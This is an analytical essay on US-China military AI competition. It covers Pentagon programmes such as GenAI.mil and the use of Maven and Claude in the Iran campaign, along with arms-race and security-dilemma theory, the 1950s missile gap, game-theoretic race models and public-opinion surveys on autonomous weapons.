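Michael has been more direct. In December 2025 he told defence reporters that China was the main possible threat to the United States and that its 15-year military build-up required "a different mindset", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon technology chief focused on far powers while administration prioritizes western hemisphere*. The headline suggests that Hegseth may have been vague because the administration was giving priority to threats closer to home. That same month, Michael joined Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, on a panel about "Advancing AI for Competitive Advantage Over China", according to the transcript in the Reagan Foundation's *Deterrence by Design* (2025). GovCIO Media reported his worry that when the Chinese make something a national priority, "they can dictate top down".

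On 25 or 26 August 2026, Michael spoke in Washington at an event on AI adoption held by the news site Breitbart. According to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti, he said the AI race might decide whether the American or the Chinese model of development prevails. In the sentence it quoted directly, he said only that American military and economic superiority would be at risk if the United States did not lead. The agency's headline, that China could overtake the United States, is stronger than that quotation.

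Senator Joni Ernst also listed China ahead of Russia, North Korea and Iran among the threats to American interests when she opened a hearing with Michael in May 2026 (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026).

Hicks had to name China in 2023 because she was asking for a particular set of drones to counter the PLA's numbers. Officials can justify almost any purchase by citing a general "race" without identifying a specific military problem, which makes it harder to check afterwards whether the money helped against China. Replicator could be judged by whether a few thousand drones would stop an invasion fleet, but it is much less clear what GenAI.mil would have to do to count as a response to the PLA.

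### What the Pentagon has delivered

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini. In the Department of War's announcement, Emil Michael said, "There is no prize for second place in the global race for AI dominance," and called AI "America's next Manifest Destiny". Five months later, he told a House subcommittee that GenAI.mil had received 65 million prompts from more than 1.4 million unique users (Michael, 2026, *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael*). Fortune (2026) reported 1.7 million users by the end of August, more than half of the Pentagon's three million staff.

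This is very fast for a government, but the figures mean less than they seem to. Users averaged about 46 prompts each over five months, or roughly two a week. That average includes people who joined late, and some users must use it all day while others tried it once. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* described the June total as "daily" users, which is hard to reconcile with an average of about 430,000 prompts a day up to May. The starting figure of 80,000 comes from before most staff had an approved tool, so the growth largely reflects wider access.

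DefenseScoop (2026) reported that staff had also built about 100,000 software agents on the platform by April, although early users had mixed reactions to the service. An agent might, for example, check a unit's purchase requests for missing forms. The count does not distinguish agents that a whole brigade depends on from those that were soon abandoned.

Michael's best example in his testimony was a planning task. The army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to write an operations order, the document that tells every part of a force what to do, for an exercise set in Latin America. Such an order can exceed 2,000 pages and used to take six to nine months. Nine writers finished this one in six weeks, but Michael gave no evidence about whether it was as good as earlier orders. It was also written for an exercise, so mistakes in it would do little harm.

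The service has not met its own standard for speed. Hegseth promised in January that xAI's Grok would join GenAI.mil that month, and OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced in February that ChatGPT would join too. In June, DefenseScoop (2026) still described both as awaiting integration, and the Pentagon announced their arrival on 31 August. Adding a new supplier takes longer than updating an existing one, so the delay doesn't prove that the 30-day rule is impossible to meet, but it suggests that the waiver board did not remove every obstacle.

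The Pentagon signed agreements with eight American companies for secret and top-secret networks around the start of May. The first demonstrations of the Pace-Setting Projects were due by 9 July. Hegseth's memorandum requires leaders to show their progress to senior officials but does not require them to publish it, so outsiders may have no way to judge a project that passes its demonstration.

The war against Iran was a much harder test. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) reported that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's model Claude through the Maven Smart System during the campaign, Operation Epic Fury. They concluded that "AI is now at the heart of American warfighting". Maven had begun by marking objects in drone video for analysts. Nine years later, commanders were using a language model inside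 it during a major air campaign, so the Pentagon can clearly use commercial AI in war. Data on how often the model's output was wrong, and how often officers caught the errors, would be better evidence of whether it should.

Budgets have grown as well. The 2026 budget request gave autonomous systems their own category for the first time, at $13.4 billion. In his Texas speech, Hegseth promoted President Trump's proposal for a total defence budget of $1.5 trillion in 2027, about 50% more than in 2026. Most of that would pay for ships, aircraft, salaries and other things largely unrelated to AI.

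The newest step is a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that officials had received near-term deadlines for preparing it, two months after Hegseth proposed it. The office that coordinates the Pentagon's AI work is also now called the Super Intelligence Office, according to the trade site Soldier Systems.

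### The case for speed

Supporters of rapid adoption argue first that it deters war. Hicks wanted Chinese leaders to consider attacking each morning and conclude that "today is not the day". An attack on Taiwan might look attractive if China could take the island before American forces found its ships, but much less so if thousands of drones were waiting near the strait with software to direct them. Drones that arrive in 2032 cannot deter an attack in 2028, so on this view the delivery date matters almost as much as the quality.

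This is a good argument for weapons that China can see and believes will work. It barely supports most of what the Pentagon has delivered since January. Helping American clerks write reports faster is unlikely to make a Chinese planner postpone an invasion. Targeting software might deter an opponent, especially after Iran, but less so if the opponent doubts the software or thinks it can jam the links. Faster deployment may also prompt China to move faster.

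A stronger argument for rapid adoption is that using a system reveals its faults. Suppose a program that finds vehicles in drone video starts marking the shadows of fence posts at sunset. Developers who trained it on daytime video might never discover the error, but an analyst would notice it on the first evening, and a corrected version could follow within a week. Ukrainian and Russian forces have improved their drones this way in combat. Hegseth has likewise ordered that feedback from operators reach developers "within days not years".

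The method works only if someone notices the error and reports it. An analyst can see that a shadow is not a truck, but a wrong entry on a list of buildings to bomb may look the same as a right one, and the mistake may go unnoticed until the building is bombed. The lessons also depend on the enemy. Software that performed well against Iran has not yet faced the attacks on satellites and data links that the PLA plans. An article from NDU Press (2026) similarly states that, in the competition over military data analysis, "there is no single way to achieve analytic superiority".

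The remaining argument is that the military should adopt AI before a war starts, because no army can connect AI models to its command systems and train people to use them in the first week of fighting. An expert quoted by The Cipher Brief expected that once models are "good enough", the advantage would shift from having the best model to deploying fastest and having the best access to operational data. A three-month lead in model quality could then disappear quickly.

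Buying AI software early is also less risky than buying weapons early in bulk, because the Pentagon can replace a model next month, which it could not do as easily with 10,000 drones. The Cipher Brief is less convincing in claiming that China can put its technology industry to work for its military "tomorrow", while the United States "has to pass a bill first", because the PLA also publishes requests, waits for bids and struggles to connect the systems it buys.

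Rapid adoption is risky when the Pentagon runs the same models that companies sell to the public. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) warned that adversaries can extract the logic of the public models underlying military systems without breaking into those systems. The PLA could buy access to a model on the day of its release, look for inputs that confuse it, and have them ready when the Pentagon installs it 30 days later. Delaying installation would not solve this, because an older public model is just as open to study. The Pentagon would need to test against such attacks and modify its versions of the models, which would take some of the time that Hegseth wants to save.

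### The case against

Critics worry most about untested systems. In May 2025, before the memorandum, Hegseth had already cut the staff of the office that oversees operational testing by about half. In operational tests, ordinary troops use equipment in realistic conditions, which often reveals faults that engineers missed. With fewer testers, a waiver board and a 30-day target, a system may go into battle without a realistic test. Faulty systems can also eventually slow adoption, because soldiers who have seen software put a friendly vehicle on a target list may refuse to use the next version, even if it works.

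Supporters reply that testing is slow because the Pentagon designed it for aircraft, which change every few years, and that soldiers without good software also make fatal mistakes. Both points are fair. Under the old process, the Pentagon would approve a model after its developer had replaced it several times. But the Pentagon should speed up slow tests rather than remove them, and the memorandum contains much more about removing tests than about designing better ones.

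The argument for speed also applies the same rule to very different risks. It is convincing for most of GenAI.mil, including tasks like drafting a travel form, where a bad draft wastes ten minutes and the best way to find out whether a chatbot can do the job is to let people try it. For targeting, where a mistake can kill civilians, the argument depends on evidence about error rates that the Pentagon has not published.

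The second objection is that officials count adoption as success. Hegseth wants to treat adoption rates as "decisive variables" and to fund systems largely by their measured use and effect. Use is easy to count, but a system's effect on a mission may be measurable only in a war, so usage figures are likely to carry more weight. A colonel whose budget depends on those figures could raise them by telling the whole staff to open GenAI.mil every morning, without improving anyone's work. The Department of War has already publicised a 1,775 per cent increase in AI users in a year.

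One argument for counting users is that a tool cannot help an army that does not use it, and the Pentagon has a long record of buying software its staff avoid. High use shows that the service is available and that many people find it worth trying. The evidence would be stronger if the Pentagon also published how many users return, how often they correct the output, and whether units that use the service perform better in exercises than units that do not.

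Companies that sell AI also gain from urgency and have little reason to tell the Pentagon to wait. Four of the 15 members of the National Security Commission on AI came from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which sell computing to the government, and the commission recommended spending more on AI. In his January speech at SpaceX, hosted by Elon Musk, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would adopt Grok, made by Musk's company xAI. Three days earlier, SpaceX had won a $739 million contract to launch military satellites, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk Hosts Defense Secretary At SpaceX Days After $739M Contract*. The timing is not evidence that one event caused the other, and SpaceX is an obvious choice for launching satellites.

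The Pentagon cannot avoid these companies, because it could not build a leading model itself. An adviser's financial interest also does not make the advice wrong. Schmidt exaggerated the dates in his 2017 warning about China, but he was right that Chinese AI would advance quickly. The practical danger is that the Pentagon will depend on a supplier it cannot replace. Hegseth's order to build systems from interchangeable parts is a sensible protection. The Pentagon soon had reason to want it, because the model it used inside Maven against Iran came from Anthropic, the company it declared a supply-chain risk in the same year.

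## Is this an arms race, and what keeps it going?

Military AI competition between China and the United States does not meet the usual scholarly definition of an arms race. AI is only a small part of American defence spending, and China does not publish what it spends. But the two militaries react to each other, and each also wants AI for reasons unrelated to the other.

### Applying the usual tests

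In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace set out a strict definition of an arms race, with four conditions:

- Two or more states increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time.
- The pressure to spend comes from their rivalry and not from domestic causes.
- Their foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other.
- Their military capabilities are roughly comparable.

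Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. In an arms race, growth passes 10 per cent and can reach 20 or 25. The naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 is a standard example. Both sides could count battleships, because each took two years or more to build and was hard to hide.

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at CNAS, applied Wallace's definition in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) and concluded that there was no AI arms race. He accepted that the United States and China arguably met Wallace's conditions of comparable strength and linked policies. But he compared AI to electricity, which armies use in almost everything they do, rather than to a weapon such as a missile or a tank. He also considered spending far too low for an arms race. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research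 and development in 2020, or about 0.7 per cent of its budget. Scharre later told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that the share was roughly 1 per cent, and called the rivalry an "adoption competition".

The $13.4 billion that the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems in 2026 was still only a little over 1 per cent of its budget. But Wallace's test concerns how fast spending grows. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Pentagon's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That is about 31 per cent a year, well above Wallace's threshold, though almost any new programme grows fast at first because it starts from very little.

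The figures also depend on what analysts count. Bloomberg's estimate for 2020 was about six times the Pentagon's request for 2021, and AI spending surely did not fall that much in a year. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* warns that there is so little agreement on which statistics matter that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants".

Wallace looked at total military spending, which is easier to measure. China announced increases of 7.2 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, which is faster than normal but below his threshold. President Trump's proposed budget for 2027 would raise US military spending by about 50 per cent. If Congress approved it and China responded with large increases, the two countries would probably meet the spending test. However, AI would play only a small part in such a race.

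### Why Scharre calls it a security dilemma

Scharre thought "security dilemma" described the competition better than "arms race". The political scientist Robert Jervis defined a security dilemma in 1978 as a situation in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Around Taiwan, for example, the PLA wants AI that finds American ships so that it can keep them away in a war. The US Navy sees a threat to its ships and buys drones to protect them. Chinese planners then see drones that could sink an invasion fleet, and look for ways to stop them.

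Scharre drew on the political scientist Charles Glaser, who pointed out that making a rival less safe can make sense because it can deter an attack. But it becomes a problem when the rival's response leaves both sides worse off. In the First World War, Germany developed chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered, and neither side gained much of an advantage.

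Scharre worried that AI could similarly speed up war. In 2016 Robert Work, then the deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that decided faster but badly. This pressure to act faster is behind Chen Hanghui's battlefield "singularity", and it could lead both sides to hand control to machines even if neither wanted to. Automated trading has already caused a similar problem in stock markets, where it has contributed to "flash crashes", in which prices plunge within minutes. Regulators now halt trading when prices move too fast, but there is no equivalent regulator to halt fighting between two armies.

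He also worried that militaries would deploy AI before testing it properly. Scharre's best example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under pressure to stay on schedule, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. In April 2000 that problem caused a crash that killed 19 people. Four crashes during the aircraft's development killed 30 in all.

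The Osprey programme shows that the Pentagon will skip tests when it is in a hurry. The programme's manager blamed the hurry on a funding deadline, and a foreign rival had little to do with it. A rival can add to this kind of pressure, as Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum suggests, but the Pentagon would still face it without one.

The choice of label matters in practice. Two states in an arms race can stop by agreeing to build less, but a security dilemma can get worse even when military budgets are flat, because each side is responding to what the other's forces can do.

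### Is spending a good measure of software?

The main objection to Scharre's argument is that spending is a poor measure of how much software adds to military power. Suppose a software update allows an army's 10,000 human-piloted drones to find and attack targets by themselves. The update might cost less than a fighter jet, so the defence budget would hardly change, but the army's opponent would face a very different threat.

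Private companies also pay for most AI development. Anthropic trained Claude mainly for commercial customers, and American forces then used it in the war against Iran. Scharre anticipated this point in 2021, replying that counting private investment would make the total much larger but the word "arms" even less suitable, since most of the money does not go into weapons. His reply is weaker now that commercial models help to run air campaigns. Wallace's definition still supports Scharre somewhat, because AI companies spend mainly to win customers and beat one another.

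The spending test therefore shows that AI is not using up national budgets the way battleships once did, but it is a poor measure of whether the two militaries are pushing each other into taking risks. Better measures would be how soon troops receive a new model, how many tests their commanders waive, and which decisions no longer need a person's approval. Neither government publishes enough to determine these.

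Countries also find it harder to know when to stop building a weapon they cannot count. Shortly before 1914, the British navy aimed to have 60 per cent more modern battleships than Germany, and both governments could check the figure. It is not clear what 60 per cent more AI would mean. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that the two sides may disagree about who is stronger, and could then go to war with each expecting to win.

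### How each side reacts to the other

China and the United States were reacting to each other before either had much military AI. Chinese generals changed their strategy after the United States defeated Iraq in 1991. Kumar (2026), in *Chinese Lessons from the US-Israel-Iran War in 2026*, adds that the 2003 Iraq War pushed the PLA towards operations in which its services fight together, and eventually to the regional commands it created in 2015 and 2016. By then the Pentagon had answered China's modernisation with the Third Offset, which PLA researchers studied closely. China's 2017 AI plan then gave Americans a reason to spend more.

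The PLA also studied American projects in detail, including Deep Green, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began in the late 2000s. Its designers wanted software that would simulate how a battle might develop while it was still being fought, so that a commander could compare options before choosing. They did not deliver the complete system. In 2016 Hu Xiaofeng and Rong Ming, who later wrote PLA Daily's article on AGI, published the lessons they drew from the project in a Chinese journal on command and control. The "command brain" that PLA researchers hope for today is a similar idea.

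An army's purchases are better evidence that it is reacting to a rival than its studies of that rival, since all competent armies read about each other. The PLA's requests for salinity maps and other aids to finding submarines make most sense as a response to the American submarine fleet. The United States openly presented Replicator as an answer to China's greater numbers. General-purpose software is harder to connect with a particular rival, since a language model that summarises reports, for example, would be useful to any army.

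American operations in 2026 gave the PLA something new to study. On 11 March, China's defence ministry criticised American use of AI in Venezuela and Iran, in answer to a question that also concerned disputes between the Pentagon and American technology companies. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch #18*, called this criticism hypocritical because the PLA is developing the same kind of capability. They also noticed that PLA writers were paying more attention to AI and describing it as central to future operations. Some of these writers worried about a "Tacitus Trap", in which repeated errors destroy officers' trust in their software.

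The clearest reaction came in a PLA Daily commentary on 23 April. According to the journalist Liu Zhen, in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*, the commentary described the campaign against Iran as a "turning point". It argued that this was the first war in which an army had used AI at every stage, from analysing intelligence to assessing the damage. It called a rapid move to AI in combat "inevitable" and necessary for the PLA to gain an advantage. It called for AI in early warning, planning, supply, drone swarms and munitions that keep working under jamming, and for "anti-AI" methods to disrupt an opponent's automated steps from finding a target to striking it.

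Those methods would be useful against systems like Maven. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) found that AI can make these steps much faster but that analysts still have to know when to question its recommendations. The PLA now has a reason to match that speed and to look for ways to feed American analysts false information.

The war does not seem to have changed the PLA's direction, however. Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026) reports that Chinese military scholars saw it as confirmation of what they were already doing. This weakens the claim that China is simply reacting to the United States, though scholars who had spent years promoting intelligentized warfare would be likely to draw that conclusion from almost any war. The American campaign probably helped them argue for going faster.

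The PLA's published lessons from Iran may be a message to Chinese officers about loyalty as much as a response to American technology. Some of the lessons concerned an "enemy within", meaning Iranians who had helped Israel. Experts told The Cipher Brief they noticed that these came out while Xi was purging his generals.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, think smaller wars between other countries probably also speed up military AI competition by showing which systems work and helping the technology spread. They are more confident about the direction of the effect than its size. If they are right, China and the United States could each speed up after watching a war that neither started.

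### Motives that need no rival

Wallace excluded military growth that comes from domestic causes, and both countries have many such causes. If American forces left the western Pacific, the PLA would have much less use for its salinity maps, but it would still want software to manage supplies, watch its own personnel and advise inexperienced officers. The Pentagon would still want to write orders faster if China disarmed, and Project Maven began with the war against Islamic State.

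China's civilian reasons for developing AI are stronger still. Its AI+ Initiative, the most complete plan for using AI across the economy, is mainly about growth and the problems of an ageing population, according to Transformer. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and the researcher Kristy Loke similarly argued in The Wire China that AI is part of China's attempt to move away from an economy based on cheap exports. The PLA benefits when Chinese companies build better models for factories and hospitals, even if nobody in those companies is thinking about the United States.

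American companies also have commercial motives, and some sell to the Pentagon. Transformer reports that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and that Scale AI won one worth $249 million. The leaders of both companies had warned that the United States must beat China. They may well have believed it, but they also had a financial reason to say it.

Domestic motives can still make the security dilemma worse. A PLA unit might buy planning software because its officers are inexperienced, and an American analyst might take the purchase as a sign that China is preparing to act faster in a war over Taiwan. Both explanations could be correct. The analyst's superiors then have a reason to speed up their own efforts, even though the unit did not intend the purchase as a signal.

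### Can the story of a race create one?

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that a false claim that China is racing to build the most powerful AI can become true. In his account, Americans make the claim, and the United States speeds up to win. Chinese leaders notice, conclude that they must not lose, and start racing themselves. He and the philosopher Stephen Cave had already warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018) that this kind of rhetoric could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely.

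In a 2026 book chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh described the story of a race for lasting world dominance through artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In The Wire China, he and Loke pointed out that Chinese leaders had not made even human-level AI a national priority, and found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They thought the real race was between American companies.

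Their evidence is good on government policy. China's latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI, and Transformer found no serious attempt by the state to gather computing power in one place. The United States has not always behaved as if it were in a race either. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly relaxed its controls on selling advanced chips to China.

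The argument is much weaker for armed forces. In March 2017, several months before the Chinese plan that caused so much alarm in Washington, Liu Guozhi urged the PLA to disrupt others before they disrupted it. American companies did not create the PLA's interest in AI, though they and American officials may have made Chinese officers more certain that the United States would not hold back.

Some evidence suggests that American statements affect Chinese debates. The Trump administration opened its July 2025 AI plan by announcing a race for "global dominance". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai at the time, where a Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. This is one anecdote, and it concerns civilian AI. In a review of writing on an "AI cold war", He and Heeks found critics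 who blame the idea for "self-reinforced militarisation", but a review of critics' opinions cannot show how large the effect is.

### The missile gap, 1957–1961

The "missile gap" is a clearer case of a false estimate that led a country to build weapons. In October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first satellite, into orbit with a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1962. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a promise to close the gap.

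Satellite photographs showed that the estimate was badly wrong, and the missile gap actually favored the United States. By September 1961, American analysts believed the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for these missiles, and historians now think about four were ready for use.

The United States kept building missiles anyway. Kennedy had sped up its missile programmes in early 1961, and by 1967 it had 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union then carried out the large build-up that Americans had feared ten years earlier, and had more of these missiles than the United States by about 1970. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, admitted in a 1967 speech that the United States would not have built so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

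The false estimate was one of several causes. The US Air Force wanted more missiles regardless of how many the Soviets had, and the Soviet leadership felt humiliated after it had to withdraw its missiles from Cuba in 1962. But the estimate gave American supporters of a build-up their best argument while Washington was deciding how much to build. By the time better information arrived, the programmes had budgets, factories and support in Congress.

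A similar mistake about AI could last longer, because satellite photographs that reveal missile sites cannot reveal an algorithm or whether a brigade trusts its software. Khrushchev's boasts frightened the United States into building missiles that he could not match for years, and Chinese and American officials who exaggerate their own progress risk provoking a similar reaction.

### A model of trust

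A simple model shows how a belief about the other side can change what a government does. Suppose that China and the United States each choose between restraint, such as fully testing targeting software before using it, and racing to field it untested. The numbers show how much one side values each result:

| One side's choice | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
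| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both sides prefer mutual restraint, which is worth 4 to each. The worst result, worth 0, is to restrain alone and face an opponent with faster weapons. Racing is worth 3 if the other side restrains and 2 if it also races. If the other side restrains with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore better only when *p* is above 2/3.

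If a government thinks there is a 0.8 chance that its rival will hold back, restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so it restrains. If several speeches by the rival's defence minister about winning the AI race lower that estimate to 0.6, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so the government races. It does so even though it still likes mutual restraint best and the rival may not have bought any new weapons. Once the rival sees it racing, the rival will probably race too, and each will get a payoff of 2 instead of the 4 that mutual restraint would have given them.

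The result depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If that rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* at any probability. A government would then race even if it were certain that the other would not. Political scientists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With the original value of 3, each side would hold back if it trusted the other, which makes the situation a trust dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because a race to build it would risk a great-power war, the loss of human control and damage to democracy.

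Ordinary military AI probably includes some dilemmas that trust could solve and some that it could not. Neither country would gain much by being the only one to let AI launch nuclear weapons, so trust could be enough for both to hold back. A drone that keeps attacking after the enemy jams its radio link might win a battle for the side that has it alone, so trust would not be enough. People who think an early lead in AI will be decisive are in effect assuming that having such weapons alone is better than mutual restraint. Earlier military technologies support this view only weakly, because leads in them were often short.

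The model also shows why rhetoric may matter less than Ó hÉigeartaigh fears. If each government already thinks the chance of restraint is only 0.3, neither making more speeches nor stopping them would make a difference. Governments also have better evidence than speeches, such as what the other side buys and how it fights.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in this kind of competition by analysing the choices of 338 participants who played against each other in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediate pay. Each unsafe choice also raised the risk that the player would suffer a setback if they won or tied. The researchers set the maximum risk at 10, 60 or 90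 per cent.

The researchers had predicted that players facing higher risks would be more careful, but found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. A player's general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe choices either, but the opponent's last move did. In the two fullest models, the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if that move had been unsafe. Players who fell behind also took more risks, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two models.

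The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so other teams need to repeat the experiment. Defence ministries also have more time to think than players in a game. But the strongest result fits the trust dilemma, since people took risks when they saw the other side doing so. The weaker result is worrying if it holds, because American officials constantly warn about falling behind, and most of the Chinese specialists Bresnick studied thought their country was already behind.

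### A model of speed and safety

In the trust model, each side either shows restraint or races. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman asked how much safety a competitor would give up. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster.

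A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that both teams in a two-team race know that the leader is ahead by a gap *g*. The leader chooses safety *s*, and enmity is *e*. The safety level that the leader can afford follows in four steps:

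1. The follower can overtake only by lowering its own safety to just below *s* − *g*. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − *g*, so overtaking is worth *s* − *g*.
2. If the follower stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s* and the follower gets 1 − *e*. Staying behind is therefore worth *s*(1 − *e*).
3. The follower will overtake if *s* − *g* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* being greater than *g*/*e*.
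4. The leader can therefore raise its safety as far as *g*/*e* without giving the follower a reason to overtake. If *g*/*e* is more than 1, the leader simply chooses full safety.

This matches Armstrong and colleagues' formula. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. The follower's expected payoff is then 0.2 whether it overtakes or stays behind, so it has no reason to take the extra risk.

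A country with a bigger lead can also do more to make its AI safe, and some Americans use this as an argument for racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the United States should build a large lead and use part of it to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would use its lead this way. Hegseth's memorandum gives their doubt some support, since it described the United States as ahead and still called for more speed.

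The model's most surprising result concerns information. One might expect teams to be more careful when they know how their rivals are doing, but Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 1:

| What each team knows | Capability varies as much as safety | Capability varies twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about either team | 50% | 0% |
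| Its own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows nothing cannot tell whether the race is close, so it chooses one level of safety for every situation. When both teams know the gap, the leader can be careful if it is far ahead, but has to give up almost all its precautions if the follower is right behind. Close races then become very dangerous, and the added safety in races with a wide gap does not make up for it. Learning about the rival does not always add to the danger, though. In the first column, the whole increase comes from each team learning its own capability. When enmity is low and capability matters little, full information can also be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

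In 1961, good information should have reassured the Americans by showing that they were far ahead. This fits the model, in which a leader that is far enough ahead takes every precaution. Information is most dangerous when it shows that the two sides are nearly even, which is roughly how many analysts now describe Chinese and American AI models.

The model fits armed forces badly. Armstrong and colleagues assume a single prize and a finish line, but military competition has neither, because an army that fields a better drone this year may face a good defence against it next year. They also assume that safety always slows development and brings no advantage in the race, but reliability is part of what makes a weapon good. Soldiers do not want software that marks their own vehicles as targets, and Scharre noted that militaries have strong reasons of their own to want dependable equipment.

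China and the United States can both field faulty weapons at the same time, whereas in the model only the winner can cause a disaster. The model's disaster also hurts everybody equally, while faulty weapons would most endanger soldiers and civilians near the fighting. A mistake would threaten everyone mainly if it started or widened a war between the two countries.

The model's teams also cannot attack each other, so their ignorance of each other's progress cannot lead to war. If China and the United States completely hid their progress in military AI, each might feel less pressure to skip tests, but either might also start a war it would have avoided if it had known how strong the other was.

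## Does belief in a rival make limits at home harder to accept?

Americans become more willing to support AI weapons when they think other countries are building them. There is much less evidence that this belief makes governments give up limits. In the main American case, the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, officials argued mostly about who controls the software and said little about China.

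People often run three claims together:

- Leaders cite a rival when they reject limits on AI.
- Their belief about the rival causes them to reject those limits.
- Rejecting the limits is a mistake.

American leaders in business and politics often cite competition with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government in March 2025 about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". That May, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters said the country would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The Senate then removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, so citing China does not always work.

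It is harder to show that belief in a rival causes anyone to reject a limit. A company that dislikes a rule because of its cost may cite China instead because that sounds more respectable. Experiments can avoid this problem by telling some people about a rival, telling others nothing, and comparing how willing each group is to accept limits.

### What surveys and experiments show

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that most Americans, including most military personnel, opposed fully autonomous weapons. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, tested whether that opposition depended on the situation. He found more support among people told that the weapons would protect American troops, and among people told that other countries were developing them. He later told an audience that people's moral "qualms go away" in the second case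 (The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*).

Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, called Carpenter's original survey path-breaking and persuasive. Carpenter, in Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), criticised his study for prompting some people to assume that the weapons would protect troops or work better than the alternatives. People would disagree about those points in a real debate. Her criticism matters less for his result about rivals, because other countries really are developing such weapons.

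Gallup found a similar shift when it surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 39 per cent wanted the United States to develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 per cent did not. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other nations developed them first, support rose to 53 per cent and opposition fell to 32 per cent. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that strong support rose by 13 points to 25 per cent. The Axios headline names China, but the survey asked about other nations in general. Gallup also seems to have put both questions to the same people, who may have felt that the second called for a different answer. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to promote American competitiveness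 in technology.

Messages about China had less effect in an experiment by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 and published the results in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. They told everyone that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then read one of three short news articles:

- one quoted a national security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China;
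- one quoted Elon Musk on the risk that the race could lead to a catastrophic war;
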